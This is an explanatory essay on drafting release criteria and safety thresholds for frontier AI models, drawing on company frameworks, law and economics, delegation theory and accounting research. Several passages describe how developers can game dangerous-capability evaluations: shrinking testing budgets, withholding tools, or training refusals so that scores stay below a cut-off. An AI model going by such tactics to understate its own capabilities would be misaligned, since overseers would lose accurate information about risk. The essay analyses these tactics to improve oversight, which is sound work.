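# How Precisely to Specify AI Safety Benchmarks and Release Criteria, and How Over-Specified Metrics Are Gamed

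## What a release criterion is and what it means to make it precise

A release criterion is a stated condition that determines whether a developer may deploy an AI model, and with what safeguards. Some criteria list what the developer must show before release, while others describe findings that would block it. Most public criteria concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and a few severe harms: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the system. The companies that build the models wrote most of these criteria, in published policies usually called safety frameworks. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

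In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) treat release as a "go/no-go decision", a term common in risk management. They point out that a company accepts some risk every time it goes ahead, whether or not it has written down how much.

An outsider reading most published frameworks cannot tell, before anyone runs a test, what result would stop a release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve company frameworks on 65 items adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the reviewers concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether it kept its word. They scored only the documents, so a company could be stricter in private than its text suggests. Alaga, Schuett and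 Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, write that two people can read an imprecise commitment and come away with different ideas of what the developer has promised.

### The six parts of a criterion

It helps to take a criterion apart before asking how precise it is. A complete one has six parts:

1. the harm feared, for example a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital network;
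2. the capability or property that stands for the harm, since nobody can safely test for the harm itself;
3. the test that measures the capability;
4. the cut-off, meaning the test score at which the developer must treat the danger as present;
5. the consequence, such as a halt, a restricted release or stronger safeguards;
6. the person or body that decides.

An author can pin down any one of these and leave the other five loose. Existing frameworks show it happening part by part.

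OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm fairly exactly, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But Stelling and colleagues could not find what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. Older industries often state both the severity of a harm and its acceptable probability. In US aviation, as Koessler and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Such a limit on the probability and severity of harm together is a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues think AI companies should define risk thresholds but should not yet let them determine decisions, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, which describe a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards or a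 halt become necessary.

Capability descriptions vary just as much. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of the main developers. Magic, a company that builds coding models, refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new zero-days (flaws that a software's maker does not yet know about). Microsoft refers to "meaningful uplift" to an attacker. Magic's threshold is much more precise, but to test it, somebody still has to choose the attackers and targets, have the attackers work with and without the model, and price their time. Meta comes closer to describing a test. It asks whether a model can "reliably" complete complex capture-the-flag challenges (staged hacking exercises) at a professional's level, but it does not specify which challenges to use or what success rate counts as reliable.

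Cut-offs are rarer. OpenAI's 2023 trial framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key cyber operations. A later version dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. For safeguards, Stelling and colleagues found no company that had committed to a number, such as a maximum success rate for users' attempts to get round a model's refusals.

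OpenAI's framework commits the company to halting further development at its highest capability level. xAI's framework provides only that the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Because of the word *may*, xAI could cross its own threshold, carry on, and still have complied. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that experts agreed on some points but not on what measures a company should take once it breaches a threshold.

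The clearest part of a release criterion is often who makes the decision. Stelling and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy as giving the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. A clearly named decider may still lack independence. When Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it reported that the model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, welcomed the disclosure but objected that Google alone had chosen the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it, and picked the response.

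### One cyber criterion written three ways

Suppose a developer worries that attackers will use its next model to break into computer systems. It could write its release criterion in any of these ways:

- (a) No release if cyber risk is unacceptable.
- (b) No general release if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.
- (c) No general release if the model solves 25 or more of 50 unpublished hacking tasks at a stated budget, where the budget caps the computing resources the model may spend on each task.

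The example is hypothetical, although version (b) is close to the Critical cyber level in OpenAI's framework, which covers zero-day exploits against hardened systems "without human intervention". Set against the six parts, the three versions look like this:

| Part | Version (a) | Version (b) | Version (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm feared | "Cyber risk", undefined | Implied: break-ins at well-protected targets | Not stated |
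| Capability | None | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws with little help | Whatever the 50 tasks measure |
| Test | None | None | 50 unpublished tasks, fixed budget |
| Cut-off | "Unacceptable" | "Can" | 25 solved |
| Consequence | No release | No general release | No general release |
| Decider | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Version (a) leaves almost everything to the judgment of whoever applies it. A company with a launch date and a rival about to ship can call the risk acceptable, and nobody outside could show that it broke its own criterion. An official who dislikes the company could also use the same wording to hold back a harmless model. Jackson and colleagues also warn that when terms are loosely defined, the threshold can gradually rise as models improve.

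Version (b) is much harder to interpret in a company's favor. If the model has already broken into several well-defended networks on its own, a company cannot easily claim that it lacks the ability. In less clear cases, the wording leaves open whether one success in two hundred attempts means that the model "can" do it, how strong a target's defenses must be to count as well protected, and whether an hourly hint from a human operator counts as step-by-step guidance. Jackson and colleagues raise a related problem with real thresholds, which often do not make clear whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. A developer that wants to release its model could test with novices against the toughest targets available and truthfully report that it saw no such ability.

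Version (c) answers the opening question best. Anyone can say in advance that solving 25 tasks stops the general release and solving 24 does not. But it doesn't establish that the tasks have much to do with the harm. A model might solve only 20 and still be extremely good at a kind of attack the task-writers did not think of, or solve 30 because it is good at puzzles of that format and be of little use to a criminal.

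Version (c) also reverses the usual incentive. Developers normally want high benchmark scores, but a developer eager to launch wants a low score on a test for danger. Low scores are easy to produce. The developer can set a small budget, withhold useful software tools, or train the model to refuse hacking tasks, even though users may later get around the refusals. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, using prompts, tools, extra training and computing power. Version (c) specifies nothing about elicitation except the budget. Keeping the tasks unpublished gives some protection, because a developer that has never seen them cannot train a model to fail those tasks in particular. Testers call a test held-out when they keep its items from the developer and out of the training data.

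Versions (b) and (c) block only "general" release, so a developer could offer the model to a few thousand "selected" customers and still comply. None of the three versions specifies who decides, so in practice the developer does.

### Rules, standards, discretion and gaming

Lawyers describe this as a choice between rules and standards. The author of a rule fixes its content before any case arises, so applying it takes little judgement. A standard is written in general terms, and whoever judges a particular case decides what it requires. Version (c) is close to a pure rule and version (a) to a pure standard, with version (b) somewhere between. Engineers, however, use "standard" for a detailed technical specification, which a lawyer would call a set of rules. Regulators face the same choice when they decide what to require of companies. Alaga and colleagues contrast a rules-based approach,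 in which the state requires a company to implement a specific safety framework, with a goals-based one, in which the state requires the company to keep risk acceptable but does not prescribe how. Each form has drawbacks, and which works better depends on how often similar cases come up and how well anyone can foresee them.

Discretion is a decision-maker's freedom to reach different outcomes on the same evidence without breaking the criterion. Two honest panels could read the same test logs and reach different decisions under version (a), but not under version (c), at least once the tasks exist. But whoever chose those 50 tasks, the budget and the number 25 had a great deal of discretion. A precise cut-off tends to move discretion to an earlier stage, where fewer people are watching. Discretion is also useful because it lets a panel under version (a) stop a model over an alarming finding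 that no one anticipated, whereas version (c), read literally, gives the panel no grounds to do so.

Gaming means improving a measured result, or staying on the favourable side of a threshold, without the change in safety or capability that the measure is meant to indicate. It does not require lying. For example, a developer games version (c) if it lowers its model's score by halving the testing budget, but not if it removes hacking knowledge so thoroughly that attackers cannot restore it. Developers also have an incentive to game criteria that contain no test score. Koessler and colleagues include the temptation for companies to produce artificially low risk estimates among their arguments against risk thresholds.

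Such worries rest on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for moving it. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that statistical relationships in monetary policy that had looked dependable tended to break down once the authorities used them as instruments of control. The American social psychologist Donald Campbell had been developing a similar argument about social statistics, by some accounts before Goodhart's paper. He argued that the more a quantitative indicator counts in social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell's version is broader because it covers damage to the activity as well as to the number. In version (c), a count of solved tasks may track real hacking ability quite well until a release depends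 on it, as Goodhart's law suggests. The safety team may then also spend its year on those 50 tasks and neglect everything else, which is the kind of damage to the activity that Campbell described.

### From voluntary frameworks to published ones required by law

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, according to its own survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version in December, and Google DeepMind published its policy in May 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the core of these documents as "if-then commitments", in which the developer makes a specified response if a model reaches a predefined capability threshold.

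On 21 May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in France. The text, available as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they chose them, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below them. The final requirement is that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the signatories did not specify who would make that assessment. Four more companies joined later, and METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025.

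Legislators then began to build on the documents. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. The relevant measure, reprinted in METR's survey, calls for "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and describe how they define and assess their thresholds. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The Illinois law also requires independent audits.

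The California law lets companies decide what their safety frameworks say. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This probably gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a regulator would struggle to show that a developer had broken something like version (a) but could check the number in version (c). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would change this arrangement. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and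 require independent safety testing through training, development and deployment.

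## When a fixed rule works better than case-by-case judgement

Before a developer can use a precise criterion like version (c), it has to pay specialists to write 50 hacking tasks, test them on human hackers, and argue over the budget and the number 25. Version (a) takes a minute to write, but every release then needs a new argument about what "unacceptable" means.

### Writing costs against deciding costs

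The legal economist Louis Kaplow built a general theory on this difference in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Rules usually take more work to create, because the author has to work out the right answer in advance, including for cases that may never come up. Standards take more work to apply, because everyone who has to comply with one, and whoever later judges whether they did, must work out what it requires. Writing a rule is therefore worthwhile when many similar cases come up, but most of the work is wasted when there are only a few cases and they have little in common. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires than to follow a standard when they have to guess how someone will later interpret it.

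Suppose a rule takes 90 more units of effort to write than a standard but saves 9 units each time a developer makes a release decision. The rule saves effort overall only if it stays in use for more than ten decisions. This matters for tests of AI models, which can stop being useful within months because new models solve nearly all the tasks or because the tasks leak.

| Situation | Decisions before the test expires | Total saving | After the extra 90 |
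| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One developer, one decision a month, test lasts six months | 6 | 54 | −36 |
| One developer, one decision a month, test lasts two years | 24 | 216 | +126 |
| Five developers share the test, one decision a month each, test lasts six months | 30 | 270 | +180 |

A developer that specifies a short-lived test precisely and uses it alone loses money, while five developers sharing the same test save much more than they spend. This is a reason for an industry body or a government institute to write the tests. A lone developer can also do better by keeping the format, the budget and the scoring method and replacing only the tasks. If new tasks cost 45, each later round of six decisions saves 54, for a net gain of 9. The developer would still need four such rounds, or two years, to recover the 36 it lost in the first round.

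The saving of 9 assumes that every case fits the rule. If two cases in five are odd enough to need a full discussion anyway, the average saving drops to 5.4 and the rule has to last for 17 decisions.

Some parts of a criterion go out of date much faster than others. The tasks and the cut-off take a lot of work to write and may last half a year. Naming who decides, or stating that a breach stops the release, takes one sentence and can last a decade. Based on drafting effort alone, a company should settle who decides and what happens after a breach before it works on a cut-off. xAI writes that it "may" shut a system down, which seems to take no less effort than writing that it will.

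Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a legal command is from when somebody supplies the detail, two choices that are easy to confuse. A rule can be crude, like a speed limit, while a standard can become very detailed once a judge has written fifty pages on what "reasonable care" meant in one case. A company that applied version (a) and published full reasons each time would gradually build up something like case law, and its tenth decision would be much easier to make and to predict than its first. But that works only if the company treats its earlier decisions as binding, which no court makes it do.

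These sums leave out the harm from wrong decisions. If a rule's poor fit adds the equivalent of 4 per decision, the net saving falls to 5, and the rule has to last for more than 18 decisions to come out ahead. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, the possible harm from one wrong release would far outweigh everything else in the table, so a drafter should care more about whether a rule or case-by-case judgement produces fewer serious errors than about staff time.

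Kaplow's comparison is mainly about the cost of information, and it assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs. But a developer usually knows far more than a regulator about how expensive a safeguard would be, and under a standard it can use that knowledge to argue for doing less. A different branch of economics is more useful when whoever decides knows more than anyone else and wants a particular answer.

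### How much room to leave a biased expert

In delegation theory, a principal decides which choices to permit, and a better-informed agent picks among them. The principal has no other means of control, such as paying or fining the agent based on its choice.

In the simplest case, the public is the principal and a developer is the agent. The developer chooses how widely to release a model, on a scale from 0 (nobody outside the company) to 1 (everybody, without restrictions). The best level for the public, x, depends on how dangerous the model is. The developer knows x from its own tests, but the public knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The developer wants to release at x + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual level and the one it wants.

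Suppose the public sets a cap c and lets the developer choose anything up to it. The developer takes x + b whenever that is below the cap, and otherwise takes c. The cap therefore binds for every x between c − b and 1. In all those cases the release level is the same, and with squared losses the best single level for a group of cases is their average. The average of x over that range is (1 + c − b)/2. Setting the cap equal to it gives

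c = (1 + c − b)/2, and so c = 1 − b.

The developer gets the level it prefers whenever x is below 1 − 2b. At b = 1/2, no value of x meets that condition. The cap is then 1/2 and the developer always chooses it, so the public could just as well have fixed the level itself.

The table below gives the public's average loss, in thousandths, for several sizes of bias.

| Bias b | Best cap | Cases in which the developer gets its own way | Loss with no cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with the level fixed at 1/2 |
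| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 80% | 9.3 | 8.7 | 83.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 40% | 72.0 | 54.0 | 83.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% | 117.3 | 74.7 | 83.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 166.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

When the developer's bias is small, the cap hardly matters, and taking the decision away from the developer would be a serious mistake because the developer's knowledge improves the decision much more than its bias harms it. At a bias of 0.4, letting the developer choose freely is worse than fixing one level for every model, but letting it choose within a cap is slightly better than either.

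In practice, b would stand for whatever makes a company want to release more than it should, such as a rival's launch date, a funding round or the staff's shares. A cap would be a limit that applies whatever the company reports about its tests, such as restricting every new model to vetted customers for its first three months. The cap would also hold back harmless models. The public accepts that loss because it cannot tell them from dangerous models that the company describes as harmless.

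Political bias can favour too much release or too little. A minister who wants a national champion may have the same b as the company. An official who expects blame for any accident and no credit for a useful product wants less release than is right, so the algebra gives a floor at b instead of a cap at 1 − b. In practice, the official could be required to permit at least a limited release unless the tests show a listed danger.

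The public also has to guess the bias, b. If it sets the cap for a bias of 0.1 when the true figure is 0.3, its loss is 0.0093 above the minimum. The reverse error, assuming 0.3 when the true figure is 0.1, raises the loss by 0.0067. Guessing too low is therefore somewhat worse, and b is probably highest just before a launch, when the criterion matters most.

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the history of this result. Bengt Holmström set out the problem in 1977 and proved that an unbroken range of permitted choices is best under the assumptions used here. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that the range can shrink to two options if the agent's bias changes sharply from case to case. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) worked out the best permitted set under much more general assumptions and found that an unbroken range is best when the two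 sides' preferences are close enough.

Release decisions depart from the simple model in several ways. With squared losses, a release that is too wide is exactly as bad as one that is too narrow by the same amount. If the public loses four times as much from releases that are too wide, the same algebra puts the best cap at 1 − 2b, and useful discretion disappears at a bias of one third. Kleiner notes in *Optimal delegation* that most of this literature covers a single decision along one dimension. A developer chooses access, safeguards, monitoring and timing together, and could accept a cap on one while giving way on another. The public in the model also sees no evidence, whereas version (c) makes the permitted release depend on a test score. This helps as long as the developer cannot move the score, which brings back the problem of elicitation.

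The assumption that the developer already knows how dangerous its model is may be the least realistic. Tests cost money, and a developer whose release level is fixed in advance has little reason to pay for good ones. Ball and Gao study an agent who must pay to learn the right level. If the agent's bias is small, the best set of permitted choices has a cap at the top and a gap around the choice the agent would make without any information. An AI version might let a developer choose between a very restricted release and a broad one that it has to justify, but forbid the middle option it would have picked without testing. Ball and Gao also find that, for some testing costs, the principal does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one, because the gap then pushes the agent to learn with less loss to the principal. This result does not extend to an agent with a large bias.

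Many developers also return with a new model every few months, so a regulator could loosen or tighten the limits based on how the last release went. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) modelled a principal who deals with a long series of agents, and again found that when the agent's bias is small, the principal should let the agent choose freely up to a threshold.

### When a measured task crowds out the rest

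In delegation theory, the danger is a bad choice of release level, but measuring performance can also change what people work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, ask why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have a good, objective measure of output and staff who would respond to a bonus. They answer that most jobs contain several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them.

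Take a safety team with two tasks. One is raising the share of a fixed list of harmful requests that the model refuses, which is easy to count. The other is reading through long records of the model's behaviour to look for dangers nobody has thought of, which produces nothing countable in most weeks. Suppose an extra hour on the refusals is worth 3 to the public and an hour of reading is worth 5. The team does some reading anyway, out of professional pride. If management now rewards refusals, each extra hour spent on them displaces some fraction d of an hour of reading. The reward is worth introducing only if

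value of the measured hour > d × value of the unmeasured hour.

With these numbers, the reward helps as long as d is below 0.6. At 0.6 the gain and loss cancel. At 0.8 each extra hour on refusals gains 3 and loses 4, so the public would be better off if management paid a flat salary and didn't count anything. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's notation, d is the ratio of two second derivatives of the worker's cost function, and measures how much harder the second task becomes when the worker does more of the first.

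A release criterion is about as strong a reward as a company can attach to a number, since the launch and its revenue depend on the result. If a launch depends on the refusal rate alone, management will move people to work on that rate, and d will be high when the same few specialists do both jobs. Hospital waiting-time targets and car emissions tests have produced similar distortions.

By the same condition, a strong reward is harmless when two tasks support each other, because d is then negative and rewarding one increases both. For example, good tools for getting the most out of a model in a hacking test also help people who explore the model without a script. A strong reward also does little harm when a team has spare time. A company could use its own staffing records to find out how much one kind of safety work displaces another.

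A company can also change the conditions under which it applies a fixed rule. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply their model to job design, where it favours putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that a bonus for the first does not draw people away from the second. On a safety team, the people who explore the AI model freely would have their own budget and no responsibility for the release test. The company could also let its panel hold back a model that had passed the test because of something the explorers found. Passing would then no longer guarantee a launch, so management would have a reason to take the exploratory work seriously.

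### What accountants do with precise standards

The three theories don't establish how people behave when a criterion becomes more precise. The closest direct evidence comes from accounting, where regulators have argued for decades about whether to write detailed rules or general principles. Like AI developers, finance chiefs report on their own organisations and have money at stake in what they report.

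Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, surveyed 253 auditors from one of the five largest accounting firms. The auditors recalled 515 occasions on which they believed a client had tried to manage its earnings, that is, to shape its reported profit to suit itself. The researchers sorted these attempts by whether the relevant standard was precise and whether the client had arranged its business to fit the standard, which is known as structuring. Leases are the textbook example of structuring. US rules at the time treated a lease as a purchase on credit if, among other tests, the payments came to 90% or more of the asset's value. A company that wanted to keep the debt off its balance sheet could sign a lease with payments of 89%.

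When an accounting standard was precise, managers tended to structure transactions around it. When it was imprecise, they tended to use methods that needed no structuring, such as a convenient estimate. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction in those two situations. Precision therefore changed the form of the manipulation, and managers found a form that auditors would let through under either kind of standard. The survey cannot show which kind led to more manipulation overall, because auditors could report only the attempts they had noticed and remembered, and they might not have recognised a well-structured lease as an attempt at all.

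In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) ran two experiments with chief financial officers, varying the precision of the accounting standard and the strength of the company's audit committee (the part of the board that oversees the accounts). Under the less precise standard, the officers were less likely to report aggressively and agreed with one another more.

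This agreement is surprising because most arguments for rules assume that people will read an imprecise commitment differently, a concern *Grading Rubric* raises about AI. One likely explanation is that a precise rule lets finance chiefs choose the flattering answer and defend it, which some do and others don't, while a general principle makes them all consider what an auditor or a court would accept. Finance chiefs also share professional training and a long record of past cases. People who judge whether an AI model poses "unacceptable" risk have very little of either, so it would be rash to expect the same agreement from them.

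Agoglia and colleagues found that a strong audit committee made finance chiefs less aggressive under the precise standard, but found no effect under the imprecise one. This is surprising, since a vague standard seems to need more oversight. Perhaps the finance chiefs were already cautious under the vague standard, so a stronger committee had little to correct. For a developer with a numerical cut-off, the result suggests that a strong board still matters, because somebody has to check whether the company halved the testing budget to get its score.

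Some evidence also favours precision. *Audit Committee Support for Auditors* reports an experiment on a dispute over an adjustment that an auditor had proposed. Audit committee members backed the auditor more strongly when the disputed item could be measured precisely. An internal safety team that wants to stop a launch is in much the same position as that auditor, and may find it easier to persuade a board with "the model solved 31 of 50 tasks and our limit is 24" than with a general sense of alarm.

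Both findings could hold at once. A precise standard may encourage more aggressive reporting and also make objections more effective, and the net effect would depend on how strong the objectors already are. The finance chiefs in the experiments worked in a profession with outside auditors, a securities regulator and a real risk of lawsuits, whichever standard they received. An AI company that applies version (a) to its own model may face none of these. If the finance chiefs were cautious because they feared a later challenge, a vague AI criterion would need a comparable threat behind it to work as well.

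### Simple rules when little is known

A drafter who decides on a rule still has to choose how detailed to make it. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) argues for simple rules even though finance is very complicated. Andrew Haldane gave it as a speech to central bankers while he was the Bank of England's director for financial stability. The title refers to how a dog can catch a frisbee without solving equations of flight, by running so that the angle at which it sees the frisbee stays roughly constant. The speech calls such shortcuts heuristics.

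The speech criticized the Basel accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. The first accord ran to about 30 pages in 1988, and the third to more than 600. Much of the growth came from risk weights, which let a bank hold less capital against assets that look safe. When the speech compared banks that failed in the financial crisis with banks that survived, a plain leverage ratio (capital divided by total assets, with no risk weights) separated the two groups better than the more complex risk-weighted measure.

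The statistical reason to prefer a simple fixed rule is overfitting. An author who sets a hundred weights from a few past crises will fit them to chance features of those crises, and the weights will do badly in the next one. A rule with a single number is less prone to this. Haldane and Madouros distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not, and argue that the greater the uncertainty, the simpler the rule should be. By that reasoning, an AI criterion should be very simple, because there is no record of AI-caused catastrophes from which to estimate weights. The weights in a formula that combined twelve test results would be guesses, however rigorous the formula looked.

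Detailed rules also give companies more choices to exploit. Large banks could calculate many of their own risk weights, and each modelling choice was a chance to lower their capital requirement. A developer following a 60-page testing protocol has a similar chance with every setting the protocol lets it choose.

The main objection to a simple rule is that it ignores differences that matter. A bank that must hold the same capital against a government bond and a speculative loan has a reason to choose the loan. The leverage ratio may also have predicted failure well partly because, before the crisis, many large banks faced no binding limit on it. Once a limit binds, banks will adjust to it, and by Goodhart's law the ratio will probably become a worse predictor of failure. AI developers would have the same incentive to adjust to a single simple trigger.

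The speech called for both simple rules and more discretion for bank supervisors. This fits Kaplow's distinction between detail and timing, because a regulator can write a crude rule in advance and leave the fine detail to someone who looks at the case. For AI, this might mean a simple limit that automatically stops a general release, plus a panel that can also stop a model below the limit. The delegation model would support that arrangement as long as the panel is less biased than the developer.

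### Starting with principles and adding rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers when frontier AI regulation should use rules and when it should use principles. Principles, such as a requirement that AI systems be safe and secure, are close to what lawyers call standards. Rules give developers more certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour would serve its aim. The right balance can vary by requirement and change over time.

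They recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. Some requirements could be rules from the start, and the whole should probably become more rule-based later. The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- the risks are poorly understood and changing fast;
- many safety practices are still new;
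- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules;
- developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

The first two are versions of Kaplow's argument. While nobody knows the right answer, a good rule takes a lot of work to write and will not last long. Anthropic has already loosened some of the more rigid commitments in its policy.

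The fourth and fifth count against the recommendation. They describe an agent with a substantial bias and a principal that knows little, and in the delegation model a larger bias is a reason to allow less discretion. Schuett and colleagues rely on close oversight to compensate. But a regulator with limited expertise cannot oversee developers closely, and building that expertise takes years. Until then, a developer could treat "safe and secure" much as it would treat version (a). A government that cannot provide that oversight would probably do better to begin with a few crude rules, such as a fixed waiting period before general release, even though those rules would sometimes hold back harmless models.

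They partly allow for this, writing that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if someone disputes the assumptions. The last assumption can also be disputed. A large developer can hire lawyers to work out what a principle requires and can survive a wrong guess, but a small one may stay out of the market or copy the largest companies. Copying also weakens enforcement, because a regulator will find it hard to penalise one company for a lenient reading that all its competitors share.

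The shift to rules also has to happen at some point, and developers that have built their procedures around a loose principle will have reasons to resist it. While tests keep expiring within months, they can argue that it is too early to write a rule, and Kaplow's arithmetic supports them. A government could respond by moving one requirement at a time. It could immediately set rules for who decides, what happens after a breach and what the developer must report, because these are easy to specify and slow to go out of date. It could leave the choice of tasks and the cut-off to judgement for longer, provided that someone other than the developer does the judging.

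## Wording a danger threshold

Someone has to write down which danger the tasks should detect before choosing the tasks or the cut-off. Most companies start with a harm and work backwards to an ability they can test. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes these steps in more detail than most. Meta announced the current version, the second, on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.

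One outcome Meta wants to prevent is the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, causing mass casualties or heavy financial losses. For each outcome, Meta writes a threat scenario describing how the harm could occur and lists the abilities a model would need to contribute to it. In this case, the model would need to find and exploit flaws in large, real codebases, which a tester can measure.

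Each step leaves out some risks. Meta includes only harms that are plausible, catastrophic, new, and either immediate or irreparable, so other company processes handle harms that build up slowly. An attacker may also take a route that nobody listed, and Meta concedes in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk it had not already listed.

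### The words that need judgement

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes companies' biological thresholds as slight variations on one question: can the model significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources? The writer of such a threshold has to specify the attacker, the amount of help, the baseline for comparison and the result. The table gives the general formula in its first row, followed by three company thresholds. Two of the three come from Amazon, whose framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

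| Threshold | Attacker | Amount of help | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common biological formula | People with limited scientific expertise | "Significantly enabling" | Other available resources | Obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat |
| Amazon, weapons | A non-expert | "Material uplift" | Public research or tools | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
| Amazon, cyber | A "moderately skilled actor" | "Material uplift" | Public research or tools | Find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation |
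| Meta, software flaws | Not stated | "Significantly less cost and/or time" | What is feasible without frontier AI | Find and exploit flaws that take expert teams a month or more |

The choice between "or" and "and" can change which models cross a threshold. Under the common wording, a model crosses the threshold if it helps someone obtain, produce *or* deploy a biological threat. Amazon's version requires that the person could reliably produce *and* deploy one. A model that enables a novice to produce a weapon but doesn't help them deploy it would cross the first threshold but arguably not the second.

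Amazon and Meta fill some of the blanks with useful detail. Amazon explains that a moderately skilled attacker might have an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber work, so a tester knows roughly whom to recruit. Testers can also check Meta's "one month or more", although they would have to estimate how long an expert team would have needed. But the two companies describe the amount of help only with the words "material" and "significantly", so a tester can't tell whether a 10% improvement is enough.

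The baseline is easier to overlook. Suppose companies treat a rise of 10 percentage points in novices' success at a laboratory task as significant, and novices succeed 10% of the time without AI. Three companies then release models one after another, which raise the success rate to 18%, 26% and 34%. If each company compares its model with the best tool already on the market, each finds a rise of 8 points and no model crosses the threshold, even though novices now succeed more than three times as often as they did without AI. If the companies had to compare their models with novices working without AI, the second model would already have crossed it.

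Several frameworks permit such comparisons. Stelling and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's policy as allowing the company to consider whether another public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. Google reasons that its own release is then less likely to add much risk. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a similar clause, under which it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had gone ahead without them. This reasoning is sound for a single release, since withholding a model does little good when people can already download an equally dangerous one. But when every company reasons this way, the accepted level of danger rises with each launch.

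Meta has partly fixed this. Its first framework counted a harm as new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and resources. The second adds "but without access to general-purpose AI", which takes rival models out of the baseline. However, one way for a model to reach Meta's highest tier is still that deploying it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and no safeguard would be enough. Under a literal reading, two companies with equally dangerous models could each deny that its own was unique.

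Anthropic splits chemical and biological danger into two levels. CB-1 covers known weapons, and the test is whether the model can significantly help people who have basic technical training. CB-2 covers novel weapons and focuses on attackers who already have money and expertise. The split makes sense because helping a beginner follow a known method is a different ability from helping experts invent a new one. But it also requires a judgement about novelty, and biologists might disagree about whether a known pathogen with one altered trait counts as a new weapon.

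OpenAI's cyber levels depend more on the target. In the framework it published in April 2025, a model could reach High by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. To reach Critical, it had to produce working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It could also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. "Many" could mean five systems or five hundred. "Reasonably" is worse, because defences improve every year, and a network that was reasonably hardened in 2025 may be an easy target by 2027. The same test result might therefore count as High or not, depending on which year's defences the tester used as the standard.

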